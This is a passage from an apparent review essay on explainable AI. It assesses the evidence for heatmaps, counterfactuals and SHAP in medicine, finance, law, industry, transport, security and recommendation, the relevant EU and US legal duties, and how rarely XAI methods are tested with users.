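The largest experiment that Ud Din and colleagues found on wrong advice involved 92 radiologists, who made 2,760 decisions. Neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with numerical scores made them less likely to follow the AI's mistakes. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so a flaw in Grad-CAM or any other method can't explain the result. In a separate eye-tracking study, physicians paid no more attention to saliency explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This may partly explain why the heatmaps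 didn't help the radiologists avoid the AI's mistakes.

Results from real clinical use are mixed. In one study, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine COVID-19 work. They did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. Another study, across three centres, found significantly better diagnoses. Neither study shows what the explanations added to the predictions.

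Ud Din and colleagues conclude that examples and concepts show more promise than heatmaps, and some of the evidence supports this. In one study, 16 readers' accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar past cases, and they did not become complacent. In another, 10 clinicians who saw evidence for and against a diagnosis became better at judging when to trust the AI. Both designs make the doctor compare alternatives, which a heatmap doesn't require.

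The study described as the strongest evidence for example-based explanations is weak evidence about doctors, because its 118 participants were not medical experts. It randomly assigned them to counterfactual images, LIME or another attribution method, and the counterfactuals scored highest on trust and satisfaction. However, higher trust is not a benefit if it extends to wrong predictions.

Some of the evidence for concept-based explanations comes from prostate scans. Ten radiologists rated attribution maps poorly, mainly because the maps highlighted the wrong places, while seven radiologists in a different study responded well to interactive concept-based explanations. Both groups were small, and the studies had different designs. In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals usually considered such explanations of pregnancy scans useful, but this was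 a measure of opinion.

### Can validation replace explanation?

These results support an argument that hospitals should put their effort into testing models instead of explaining them. Doctors can prescribe a drug whose mechanism nobody fully understands if trials have shown that it works. On this view, an AI system needs the same kind of evidence, and a heatmap adds only false reassurance. Chapagai and colleagues similarly recommend that hospitals monitor a model through its confidence and adjust its thresholds on local patients before using it.

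Validation gives averages, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. If a model is right 95 per cent of the time, the doctor still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 5 per cent. Current heatmaps don't seem to solve this problem. In Chapagai and colleagues' experiment, the model's confidence was a better guide than the heatmaps, but only a modest one, since 42.1 per cent of the more confident flags in Hanoi were still false alarms.

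Another objection is that a model can pass its tests for the wrong reasons. Suppose it recognises a collapsed lung by the tube that doctors insert to treat it. It will do well on patients from the same hospital but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis. Heatmaps of many such cases might reveal the problem to a developer. Tests on untreated patients would reveal it too, and would also show how many cases the model misses, but someone has to suspect the tube before thinking of the test. An explanation can prompt that suspicion.

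Each hospital also has to validate a model on its own data. With thresholds set at the training hospital, DenseNet-121 detected 42.4 per cent of cases of fluid in the lungs at that hospital but only 0.8 per cent at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well by likelihood of fluid, so new thresholds could have recovered many of the missed cases. A hospital that relied on the original validation would not have known about the drop in detection, and heatmaps would not have fixed the thresholds.

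Fotopoulos and colleagues raise a more practical objection, that doctors may not adopt even an accurate system if it can't show how it reached its conclusions. They add that the European Union's AI Act classes AI for cancer diagnosis as high-risk, so hospitals must be able to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Ud Din and colleagues dispute the assumption behind such rules, arguing that the evidence doesn't support the idea that any explanation makes a system safer. A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that a particular explanation helps doctors catch errors.

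Other explanation formats may still be useful despite the weakness of heatmaps. Explanations based on similar cases or medical concepts have been tested far less, and a doctor who disagrees with a model may need some account of its reasons to challenge it.

The case for validation also assumes that someone has carried it out. Fotopoulos and colleagues cite a review of more than 900 AI devices approved for sale in the United States, 717 of them for radiology. The review found prospective testing, meaning tests on new patients as they arrived, for only 33 of the 717. A hospital that bought one of the others and used it without explanations would often have had no prospective trial to rely on instead.

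## Finance, law, industry, transport and recommendation

Researchers have studied explanations for particular fields much less outside medicine. Of the 137 articles that Islam and colleagues reviewed, 48 per cent had no specific field, 22 per cent concerned healthcare, 7 per cent industry and 5 per cent transport. Finance and the courts each had 2 per cent, or about three articles. User studies were most common for recommender systems, which suggest films, products or news. Experiments in real settings appeared only in healthcare and industry.

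### What newer reviews add

*Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) covers 512 journal articles from January 2021 to February 2024. It excluded papers that proposed a general method without applying it, which rules out Islam and colleagues' largest category. Health is still by far the largest field. Environmental science, industry and security also rank high, with applications from monitoring groundwater to detecting intruders in computer networks. Finance remains small, accounting for 1 per cent of the articles that use neural networks (about 3 articles), 6 per cent of those that use tree-based models (about 11) and 9 per cent of those that use linear or logistic regression (about 4). Some of these articles may be counted under more than one model.

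Of the 65 studies with people that Mangold and colleagues reviewed, 9 concerned consumer and lifestyle products, such as fitness apps, 8 concerned healthcare and 8 concerned entertainment, mainly games. Health doesn't dominate these studies, probably because people who play games are easier to recruit than people who practise medicine.

A study can also be set in a field without showing much about it. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) classed 69 per cent of the user studies it reviewed as tests of a general idea about explanations and only 7 per cent as studies of a particular application. The general studies often used simplified, fictional tasks and no real users. *Effects of Explanations in Human-AI Interaction* (Reinhard, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 107 experiments. Most ran online, many used mock-ups, and only a few used a working AI system.

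With those limits in mind, the fields differ roughly as follows:

| Field | Typical data | Main readers | Usual formats | Usual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Tables | Applicants, bank staff, regulators | SHAP values, short lists of reasons | Accuracy of the model, computed metrics |
| Law and public decisions | Case files, text | Judges, officials, people affected | Rules, highlighted text, similar cases | Ratings of fairness and trust |
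| Industry | Sensor readings, event logs | Engineers, operators | Scores for each sensor, rules | Computed metrics, known faults |
| Transport | Camera images | Developers, passengers, investigators | Attention maps, sentences | Similarity to human text, effect on steering |
| Security | Logs, transactions | Analysts | Feature scores beside an alert | Accuracy of the detector |
| Recommendation | Ratings, clicks, purchases | Customers | One short sentence | Satisfaction, choices |

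### Finance: reasons for a refusal

Most lending data are tabular, which suits explanations that score each feature. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes SHAP as widely used to assess credit risk and detect money laundering. It also reports that banks are experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into text for call-centre staff, relationship managers and compliance officers.

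A refused applicant usually receives a much shorter explanation. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses credit to give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Lenders often use standard phrases, known as reason codes, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

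The official commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable ways to select reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose those who only just passed have an average income of 32, a debt of 12 and 2.4 years in the job, which gives exactly 40 points. The refused applicant in the loan example then gets these differences:

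| Compared with | Income | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −20 | −15 | −10 |
| Applicants who only just passed | −4 | −24 | −2 |

As with SHAP, the choice of baseline determines whether the notice begins with income or with debt, and either would be acceptable. The lender could list all three features here, but the commentary advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, so a lender whose model uses fifty features has to choose which reasons to give.

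An applicant who is given the principal reasons "debt, income, time in job" learns which factors counted against them, but not how much less debt would have been enough. The commentary also allows a lender to write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. A counterfactual such as "with an income of 45, you would have got the loan" gives the applicant a target but leaves out the debt, so it would be a poor way to meet a duty to state all the principal reasons. A bank that wants to account for its decision and also help the applicant needs to provide both the list of reasons and a counterfactual.

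The reasons should also stay the same if the applicant asks twice. *TRACE* (2026) argues that LIME fails this requirement because it samples randomly, and calls this a structural problem that cannot be patched. That is too strong, since a bank could use many more samples, or store the random seed and reproduce the explanation exactly. But storing the seed only hides the variation. If another seed would have put income first instead of debt, the bank still has no good reason to prefer the explanation it sent.

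### How finance researchers evaluate explanations

In fraud detection, little of this testing concerns the explanations themselves. *Methodological Challenges in Explainable AI for Fraud Detection* reviewed 49 articles and found that more than 80 per cent used the model's predictive performance as a stand-in for the quality of its explanations. Predictive performance does not show whether an explanation is accurate, because a model can catch nearly every fraud while its SHAP chart misrepresents how it does so.

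The review's other main finding concerns data preparation. Fraud is rare, so developers often add artificial fraud cases to make the two classes more balanced. According to *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026), doing this before setting aside test data distorts the background SHAP uses for comparison. Suppose a model's average output is 3 per cent for real transactions but 50 per cent for the balanced data. A transaction that scores 30 per cent is much more suspicious than a typical real one, and its SHAP values should add up to +27 percentage points. With the balanced data as the background, they add up to −20. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but an analyst who sees the negative total could conclude that the transaction is unusually safe.

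Some studies propose a measure for the explanations. *A Method for Evaluating the Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2025), which studies corporate bond defaults, uses the correlation between LIME and SHAP results to measure how interpretable a model is, because the two methods should agree about a model that is easy to interpret. But for a linear model with independent features, they can agree because both recover the same weights, and for a complex model they can agree on the same mistake. The measure may therefore show how simple a model is, but it can't show whether an investor would understand the model or make better decisions with it.

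### Law and public decisions

The legal applications in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* include finding the reasons behind a judge's decisions, screening child-welfare cases, and predicting whether women who report violence by a partner will withdraw from the legal process. Rules are a natural explanation format in law because statutes set conditions, and explanations that cite similar cases resemble the way lawyers argue from precedent.

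The resemblance can mislead when the software leaves out legally relevant facts. For example, two people might miss the deadline for a benefit claim, one of whom was in hospital. If the software records only age, income and the date of the claim, it may present the cases as nearly identical, although a lawyer would consider the hospital stay decisive. The explanation could be faithful to the model but rely on a comparison that a court would reject.

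Reinhard and colleagues cite experiments in which case-based explanations lowered people's perceptions of fairness when they appeared alongside other types. They also cite evidence that explanations of single decisions are more effective than global ones at convincing people that a system is fair. These fairness ratings are hard to use as a measure of explanation quality. If an official refuses someone a benefit because a few superficially similar people did not qualify, the person is right to find that unfair, but an explanation that omits the comparison would get a better rating.

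In Krishna and colleagues' study, different methods often gave conflicting explanations for the same defendants, so feature scores also need caution. A defendant who wants to contest a prediction of reoffending would need to know which method produced the stated reasons and why the court's supplier chose it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can generally contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. They also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "explanation of the decision" appears only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself, so lawyers argued for years about whether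 the GDPR contains a right to an explanation.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

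That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation, though the court did not prescribe a method. For the refused loan applicant, an American notice could list only "income, debt and time in job", while a European bank might explain that an income of 45 would have changed the outcome. The American notice omits the income needed for approval, and the European explanation omits debt and time in job.

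The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions don't apply if a loan officer genuinely weighs the evidence. However, the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A bank therefore can't necessarily avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk AI system's output, even if a person has the final say. If such a decision significantly affects someone, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals, along with uses in areas such as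 employment, education and public benefits. The entry on credit scoring explicitly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

Under the text that the EU adopted in 2024, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify and regulate high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. It did not propose postponing Article 86, but the right in that article covers only high-risk systems, so its practical force depends on when the classification rules start to apply.

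None of these laws specifies a faithfulness test. A bank could satisfy their wording with a clear, plausible explanation that misstates what the model did, unless a regulator or court could check the explanation against the model.

### Industry: finding the fault

Industrial models often take sensor readings as input. A machine with 20 sensors that each record one value per second produces 12,000 readings in ten minutes, and an attribution method can assign a score to each. A maintenance engineer needs to know which part to inspect, so the software might add up the scores for each sensor.

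Adding up a sensor's scores over time can hide evidence of a fault. A vibration sensor might score +9 during a burst of shaking and −8 in the quiet period that follows, for a total of 1. A temperature sensor with a total of 3 would then rank first, although the burst was the strongest evidence of a fault. Adding the absolute values instead gives the vibration sensor 17 and puts it first. But this method could also give first place to a sensor whose readings consistently lowered the predicted risk, which would send the engineer to a healthy part.

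In industry, engineers can test an explanation by damaging a part on a test rig and checking whether the explanation points to it. They then know exactly where the fault is, a certainty that a radiologist's outline rarely provides in medicine. But a faithful explanation can fail this test, because the test measures whether the explanation helps to locate faults. For example, if a blocked pump overheats a pipe further along, the model may predict the breakdown from the pipe's temperature. A faithful explanation would then highlight the pipe, and the engineer would have to work back to the pump.

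### Three explanation styles in process monitoring

Companies also use models to monitor multi-step processes, such as filling an order or handling a claim. The model uses a log of the steps so far to predict what will happen next. Before 2025, the few evaluations of explanations for these predictions mostly computed fidelity or stability, and only two involved users.

Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, compared feature scores from LIME, rules from anchors, and counterfactuals from DiCE. Each of 179 participants judged four cases, and the model's prediction was right in two of them and wrong in the other two. Participants made a decision after seeing the prediction, then saw an explanation in one style and decided again. Half the groups read that the model was 96 per cent accurate and half that it was 63 per cent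 accurate, although everyone saw the same model. The table shows the average number of correct decisions out of four, before and after the explanation:

| Explanation | Told 96% accurate | Told 63% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Feature scores | 2.14 → 2.21 | 2.13 → 2.45 |
| Rules | 2.27 → 2.23 | 2.39 → 2.52 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.70 → 1.85 | 2.39 → 2.84 |

Across both accuracy labels, counterfactuals raised the number of correct decisions by 0.31, a statistically significant gain, but participants liked them least and rules most. The other two styles produced no significant change. Most groups did only slightly better than someone who always agreed with the model, who would have got two of the four cases right. Before the explanations, people who believed the model was 96 per cent accurate made fewer correct decisions than those who believed it was 63 per cent accurate. On average, participants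 agreed with about three of the four predictions, so they accepted many of the wrong ones.

The advantage of counterfactuals is less certain than it looks. Chae and colleagues tested whether each style improved decisions, but not whether counterfactuals improved them more than feature scores did. Every group had an explanation when making the second decision, so some of the gain could come from looking at the case again.

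The published averages for the group that improved most also have a problem. Accepting a right prediction counts as both a correct decision and an agreement, while any response to a wrong prediction counts as only one of the two. With two right and two wrong predictions, correct decisions and agreements can therefore add up to at most 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. After seeing counterfactuals, this group, which believed the model was 63 per cent accurate, averaged 2.84 correct decisions and 3.48 agreements, a total of 6.32. Either one of these averages or the description of the cases must be wrong.

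The experiment is weak evidence about factories because its log came from loan applications at a Dutch financial institution. The researchers also added made-up values for features such as income and credit score. The participants were students, doctoral researchers and people recruited online, who lacked the knowledge an experienced plant operator would bring to the task.

Other researchers want machines to explain themselves without being asked. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviews 105 studies of this idea. Most were conceptual, and there was no accepted way to evaluate the results. Such a system has to decide when to explain as well as what to say, because an operator who gets a message about every routine adjustment will soon ignore them all. A useful evaluation would therefore count unnecessary and missing messages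 as well as rate the wording.

### Transport: attention maps and sentences

Many driving models that predict steering and speed from camera images use attention to weight regions of the image, and developers can display these weights as a heatmap. Attention weights do not necessarily show what affected the output, so in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017), Jinkyu Kim and John Canny masked each highlighted region in turn and kept only those whose removal changed the predicted steering. This brings the heatmap closer to a faithful explanation, although the model was not trained on masked images.

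In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), Kim and colleagues explained a driving model's actions with sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They collected descriptions of the car's actions and the reasons for them from about 77 hours of driving video, then trained a text generator on this data. In one version, they also trained the generator to attend to the same parts of the image as the driving model, which ties the sentences to the model more closely than training on human text alone. They evaluated the sentences with overlap scores such as BLEU and with human judges.

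The human reasons are an imperfect standard for judging a model's explanations. People drove the cars in the videos, and annotators watched the footage and inferred why each driver had acted. The reference sentence therefore describes a human driver, so a generator may reproduce it perfectly and still be wrong about why the model braked. Suppose the sentence cites a red light, but the model actually responded to the car in front. That model might fail to stop at a red light on an empty road. A better test would be to edit the light out of the image and check whether the model still brakes.

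Timing also limits the format. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres in the two seconds it might take to read a sentence. Text can reassure a passenger or help an accident investigator, but a driver who must take control needs a signal that is much faster to understand. A study in which people rate sentences at a desk can't show whether a format works in that situation.

### Security: alerts and analysts' time

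*Explainable AI in Insider Financial Fraud Detection Models* reviewed 107 studies from 2015 to 2025 on detecting insider fraud and threats, and found that the field relies heavily on post-hoc feature attribution. It warns that alerts without explanations weaken analysts' trust and complicate incident response.

Trust is a risky goal for explanations when most alerts are false. Suppose a network records a million events a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest produces about 1,090 alerts, of which about 8 per cent are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, analysts need about 91 hours to check one day's alerts. An explanation that shortens each check to four minutes saves about 18 hours.

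Saving analysts time is worthwhile only if they still catch the attacks, because a chart that makes alerts look harmless would save even more time. A proper evaluation would therefore measure both the minutes spent on each alert and the number of attacks that analysts dismiss, neither of which can be inferred from the detector's accuracy.

In security, explanations can also help the people the system is meant to catch. If a fraudster learns that a payment triggered an alert because it exceeded a certain amount, they can keep the next payment just below it. Counterfactuals show people what to change to get a different outcome, which is useful to a loan applicant but dangerous here. The people an alert concerns may therefore have to receive a vaguer explanation than the analyst does.

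### Recommendation: satisfaction and sales

Explanations for recommendations are usually one line long, such as "because you watched this film". Recommenders use large tables of ratings and clicks, but customers rarely see feature scores. Reinhard and colleagues found that the few experiments on explanations before the field's rapid growth from 2018 were mainly about recommenders. Online shops and film sites have many users and can easily record their choices, which helps explain why user studies are so common in recommendation research.

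In *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl showed 78 users of a film site 21 ways to explain a recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A simple bar chart of similar users' ratings of the film did best. Some displays did worse than no explanation.

The question measures persuasion, which is useful to the site but not always to the customer. Suppose 100 people see each of two explanations. With the first, 60 watch the film and 30 enjoy it. With the second, 45 watch it and 36 enjoy it. The first explanation gets more people to watch, but only half of them enjoy the film, compared with 80 per cent for the second. In 2005, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney designed a test for this difference. People rated a book after reading only the explanation, then again after learning more about the book. A good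 explanation keeps the two ratings close. The chart of similar users' ratings, which had performed best in the earlier study, led people to overestimate the books.

Even Bilgic and Mooney's test doesn't measure faithfulness. The explanation "Because you like crime novels" may help a customer judge a book accurately even if the shop recommended it for its profit margin. To test faithfulness, a researcher would have to remove the crime novels from the customer's history and see whether the recommendation disappears.

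### Why the fields differ

The choice of explanation method depends largely on the type of data. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* found that researchers often use SHAP and LIME for tabular data, and gradient methods such as Grad-CAM for images and other complex data. It also found that tree-based and regression models are unusually common in finance, and suggests this is because people there especially want to see how models work. The type of data may also explain this, since such models perform well on tabular data and a bank might choose them even if nobody wanted an explanation.

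The data alone doesn't determine the format of an explanation. For the same loan record, a developer may receive a SHAP chart, an American applicant a list of reasons, and a European applicant a counterfactual. Recommender systems also use tabular data, but they give customers a one-sentence explanation.

These cases suggest that the format depends on the reader, as it should, but this is truer of the one-line explanations that customers see than of the research. Fraud analysts, credit officers and bond investors make quite different decisions, yet studies for all of them rely on SHAP. Mangold and colleagues found text in 49 of their 65 studies and graphics in 43, so many studies across very different applications combined the two. Available software and the habit that Krishna and colleagues found among data scientists probably each influence the format as much as readers' needs do.

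Legal duties best explain the wording of a credit refusal, but they don't explain why SHAP is just as common in areas where no applicant has a right to reasons, such as research on bond defaults. A legal duty may also produce a format very different from the explanation people usually see. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. This is a global explanation in a document that few customers read. Sites provide the more familiar explanation, a sentence beside a recommended film, because it is useful to them.

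Explanations can also work differently when the data, readers and legal duties are much the same. In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people recruited online to judge short claims with the help of text written by a language model. Some texts discussed a claim's wording, and others its social context, such as who had made it. People detected misinformation more accurately when the two agreed, but did no better than with no explanation when they conflicted. For claims about COVID-19, the effect depended on which text came first, but Gong and colleagues found no such dependence for political claims. Chae and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which rules and feature scores improved stock-trading decisions only when the AI was highly accurate. They also cite a follow-up with texts and images, in which the effect of each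 style changed with the task. A bank or a factory therefore can't assume that a format will help its own staff because it helped people somewhere else.

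## How many proposed methods are evaluated, and how well

Reviewers have put the share of XAI papers that test explanations on people at 22 per cent, 11 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The figures differ mainly because the reviewers searched different literature and counted different things. Of two narrower reviews, *SoK* (2022) covers explanations in computer security, and *What's meant by explainable model* (Mainali and Weber, 2023) covers papers that apply AI to a practical problem and call the model explainable.

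| Review | Papers examined | What the reviewers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Only anecdotal evidence | 33% |
| | | Some quantitative evaluation | 58% |
| | | A user study | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 on explainability, three conferences, 2023–2024 | A claimed test of faithfulness | 56% |
| | | A claimed user study | 11% |
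| *SoK* | Papers on computer security | A user study | 14% |
| Mainali and Weber | 187 applied papers that mention SHAP or LIME, 2016–2022 | Any evaluation of the explanations | 19% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 on XAI, about a decade | A human study, found through words in the title or abstract | 0.7% |

### What the conference papers measured

About 103 of the 312 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review only showed a few reasonable-looking explanations. The other 67 per cent went beyond examples. Of all the papers, 58 per cent had a quantitative evaluation and 22 per cent had a user study, so at least 13 per cent must have had both.

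Roughly 69 of the 312 papers had a user study. About 16 papers tested the method on domain experts, which is 23 per cent of those with a user study and 5 per cent of all 312. Later authors have sometimes misread the 23 per cent as a share of all the papers. *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)*, for example, lists it that way beside the other three figures, which makes tests with experts look more than four times as common as they were.

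An older figure has changed meaning in a similar way. According to Nauta and colleagues, 5 per cent of the papers in a 2018 review by Adadi and Berrada evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. The *Overview* describes the same 5 per cent as papers with an empirical evaluation, a term it uses for tests with people. Stefanowski cites what appears to be the same count as the share of papers that focused explicitly on deeper evaluation. Readers could easily mistake these three descriptions for separate findings.

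Of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation in Nauta and colleagues' review, 73 measured only one of the Co-12 properties, 56 measured two, and 52 measured three or more. The most common properties were coherence, or plausibility, and output-completeness, which is how fully an explanation accounts for the model's outputs. Correctness, or faithfulness, was measured less often than either. Many of these papers therefore measured plausibility without testing faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues read only the main text of each paper, and authors often put extra experiments in an appendix, so the papers probably tested somewhat more than these counts show.

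In Nauta and colleagues' sample, quantitative evaluation became slightly more common between 2016 and 2020 and purely anecdotal evidence less common, while the share of papers with a user study stayed at around 20 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a share of 11 per cent in 2023 and 2024, but this may not show a decline, because Nauta and colleagues also sampled conferences on computer vision and language. When Moshkovitz and colleagues checked one conference of each kind from 2025, the share was about 19 per cent at both, though the samples were small (the published fractions fit 5 of 26 papers and 11 of 56). Their main sample also contains many papers on mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. Much of that work aims at scientific understanding and isn't meant for a particular user.

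The 11 per cent is also uncertain because it comes from a language model's reading of the papers. The researchers checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 22. An error rate of 12 per cent could badly distort a share of 11 per cent, and the check doesn't show how many of the errors concerned user studies. The model also recorded only what authors claimed to have done, so a paper counts towards the 56 per cent for faithfulness however weak its test was.

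### The 0.7 per cent figure

With a librarian's help, Suh and colleagues searched the research database Scopus and found 18,254 papers on XAI. A second search narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts contained terms suggesting a human study. Three researchers scored each of these papers. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the other 237 included a human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7 per cent of the 18,254 first found.

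The result depends heavily on the second search. The published query matches "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It would find "user evaluation" but miss an abstract containing "We conducted a user study with 40 participants", because neither "study" nor "participants" is on the list. It would also miss "30 radiologists compared the heatmaps" and any human study described only in the main text.

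Suh and colleagues did not score the other 18,001 papers, so they had to assume that none of them contained a human study. They nevertheless write that fewer than 8 of every 1,000 papers that don't explicitly mention humans provide such evidence. All 128 of the human studies they found came from papers that did mention humans, so they have no data on the rest. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, is even less accurate in its own account. It describes about 1,000 papers that never mention humans, fewer than a dozen of them with any validation, but the study contains no such group.

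Other reviews confirm that Suh and colleagues' search missed a lot. Pičulin and colleagues analysed 607 XAI papers with user studies, nearly five times the 128 that Suh and colleagues found. Rong and colleagues had already collected 97 from about five years, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* covers 82 from a single field. The conference reviews by Nauta and colleagues and by Moshkovitz and colleagues include about 69 and 65 papers with user studies, from periods that don't overlap. Together that is slightly more than Suh and colleagues found, from a small part of the literature.

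Replacing 128 with 607 would give 3.3 per cent, but this is not a reliable correction because some of the 607 papers may not be among the 18,254. The first search required a phrase such as "explainable AI" or "interpretable machine learning" in the title or abstract, so it might have missed a paper called "Explaining image classifiers". The 18,254 also include papers that propose no method to test on users, such as philosophical arguments.

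Suh and colleagues anticipated some of this, arguing that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true share would be only 7 per cent. This is a fair defence of the claim that most XAI papers have no human study, which every count in the table supports, but it doesn't justify the "fewer than 1%" in their paper's title.

The part of the study based on reading papers is more reliable. Of the 237 relevant papers whose abstracts used terms such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", 109 had no human study. Some authors considered their model explainable by design. Others considered it enough to have trained the model on data from people or compared its explanations with human labels.

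The evaluations in the 128 papers that did involve people were often weak too. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants, and several relied on only two or three domain experts. Some asked little more than whether participants thought the system was explainable. Others had participants choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors. Pičulin and colleagues found similar weaknesses in their much larger sample.

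### Calling a model explainable

Mainali and Weber examined how often researchers who apply AI to a practical problem call their model explainable just because they have run a method such as SHAP on it. They searched Scopus for freely available papers from 2016 to 2022 and ended up with 187. In 152 of them (81 per cent), the researchers did not evaluate the explanations at all.

| Explanation method | Evaluated | Not evaluated |
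|---|---|---|
| New method | 16 | 33 |
| SHAP | 10 | 92 |
| LIME | 3 | 14 |
| Combination of methods | 6 | 13 |

About a third of the papers with a new method evaluated it, but only a tenth of those that used SHAP alone did. Mainali and Weber used a lenient standard, accepting any qualitative or quantitative experiment on the quality of the explanations, including a case study.

Other researchers' tests of SHAP may not apply to these papers, because SHAP's scores depend on the data as well as the method. For example, a successful test at a bank whose applicants' incomes and rents are unrelated would be weak evidence about a bank where rent depends entirely on income.

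The 81 per cent describes only applied AI papers that mentioned SHAP or LIME and were not behind a paywall. Mainali and Weber's search found 487 papers, and they excluded 201 of them because of paywalls. One person did all the reading. Still, these limits are unlikely to explain a majority this large, and the review covers an audience that surveys of machine-learning conferences miss.

### Why evaluation is rare

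Cost is the most obvious reason more explanations aren't tested with their intended users. *SoK* says that security analysts' time is expensive, so researchers often measure fidelity or speed instead, or have the developers judge the explanations. The user studies it found had a median of 8 participants. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes two projects with domain experts, one on fraud in online shopping and one on matching papers with peer reviewers. Both took a lot of time, and popular explanation methods did not improve people's performance.

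The cost of a study varies greatly with who takes part. Suppose a study needs two groups of 64 people for 20 minutes each. Their time would cost about £380 for lay people recruited online at £9 an hour, and about £4,300 for doctors at £100 an hour. Recruiting 128 doctors may also be a bigger obstacle than paying them.

The expense of recruiting participants can't fully explain the lack of evaluation, though. A deletion test needs no participants, yet a third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review offered only examples as evidence. In most of the applied papers, the researchers could have run a deletion test on the model they had just trained.

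Publication incentives probably explain more of this. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* argues that the publishing culture in computer science discourages large user studies of existing methods, especially when the methods fail, because such studies introduce no new method. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77 per cent of recent papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Srinivas (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, recalls that a 2023 workshop he and several co-authors organised to attract work on applications received surprisingly few such papers.

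A researcher with a new method also has little to gain from a rigorous user study. In Haag's meta-analysis, adding an explanation to an AI's advice improved decisions only slightly on average, so a careful experiment will often find no clear benefit. Researchers can avoid that risk by showing a few attractive heatmaps instead. Practice seems to be changing, however, as the number of papers in Nauta and colleagues' sample that applied or evaluated existing methods without introducing a new one rose from 3 in 2018 to 29 in 2020.

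Researchers also disagree about what explanations are for. Stefanowski cites a review in which 97 per cent of papers said that explanations serve users, though most included no user study. "Serving users" is too vague to test. A bank could test whether an explanation helps loan officers catch wrong refusals or whether it helps applicants find errors in their records, and the same explanation might succeed in only one of these tests. Hullman complains that evaluation has degenerated into trying every criterion that doesn't depend on a task.

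People who use these methods also have difficulty evaluating them. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of XAI. To check that explanations were correct, 15 had compared them with expert knowledge, 12 had used a metric and 4 had run a user study. Five hadn't checked because the explanations matched their expectations, and another three hadn't checked and weren't sure whether the explanations were correct. Fifteen did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Respondents had mostly chosen a method because it was easy to implement (18) or popular (16), and only 10 cited rigorous research behind it.

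Even so, 26 of the 34 reported that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer the survey, and respondents judged the benefit themselves. But a developer who spots a mislabelled column in a SHAP chart has benefited in a way that no faithfulness score or user study would measure.

### Which evaluation should come first

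Some researchers want computed metrics to come before user studies because people reward explanations that look right. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* argues that most explanations raise satisfaction regardless of their quality or correctness. Nauta and colleagues collect several arguments for starting with computed metrics. User studies may favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that better reflect the network. Small changes to a method's settings can produce thousands of different explanations, too many to test on people. Early user testing can also lead researchers to drop a promising idea or pursue a poor one.

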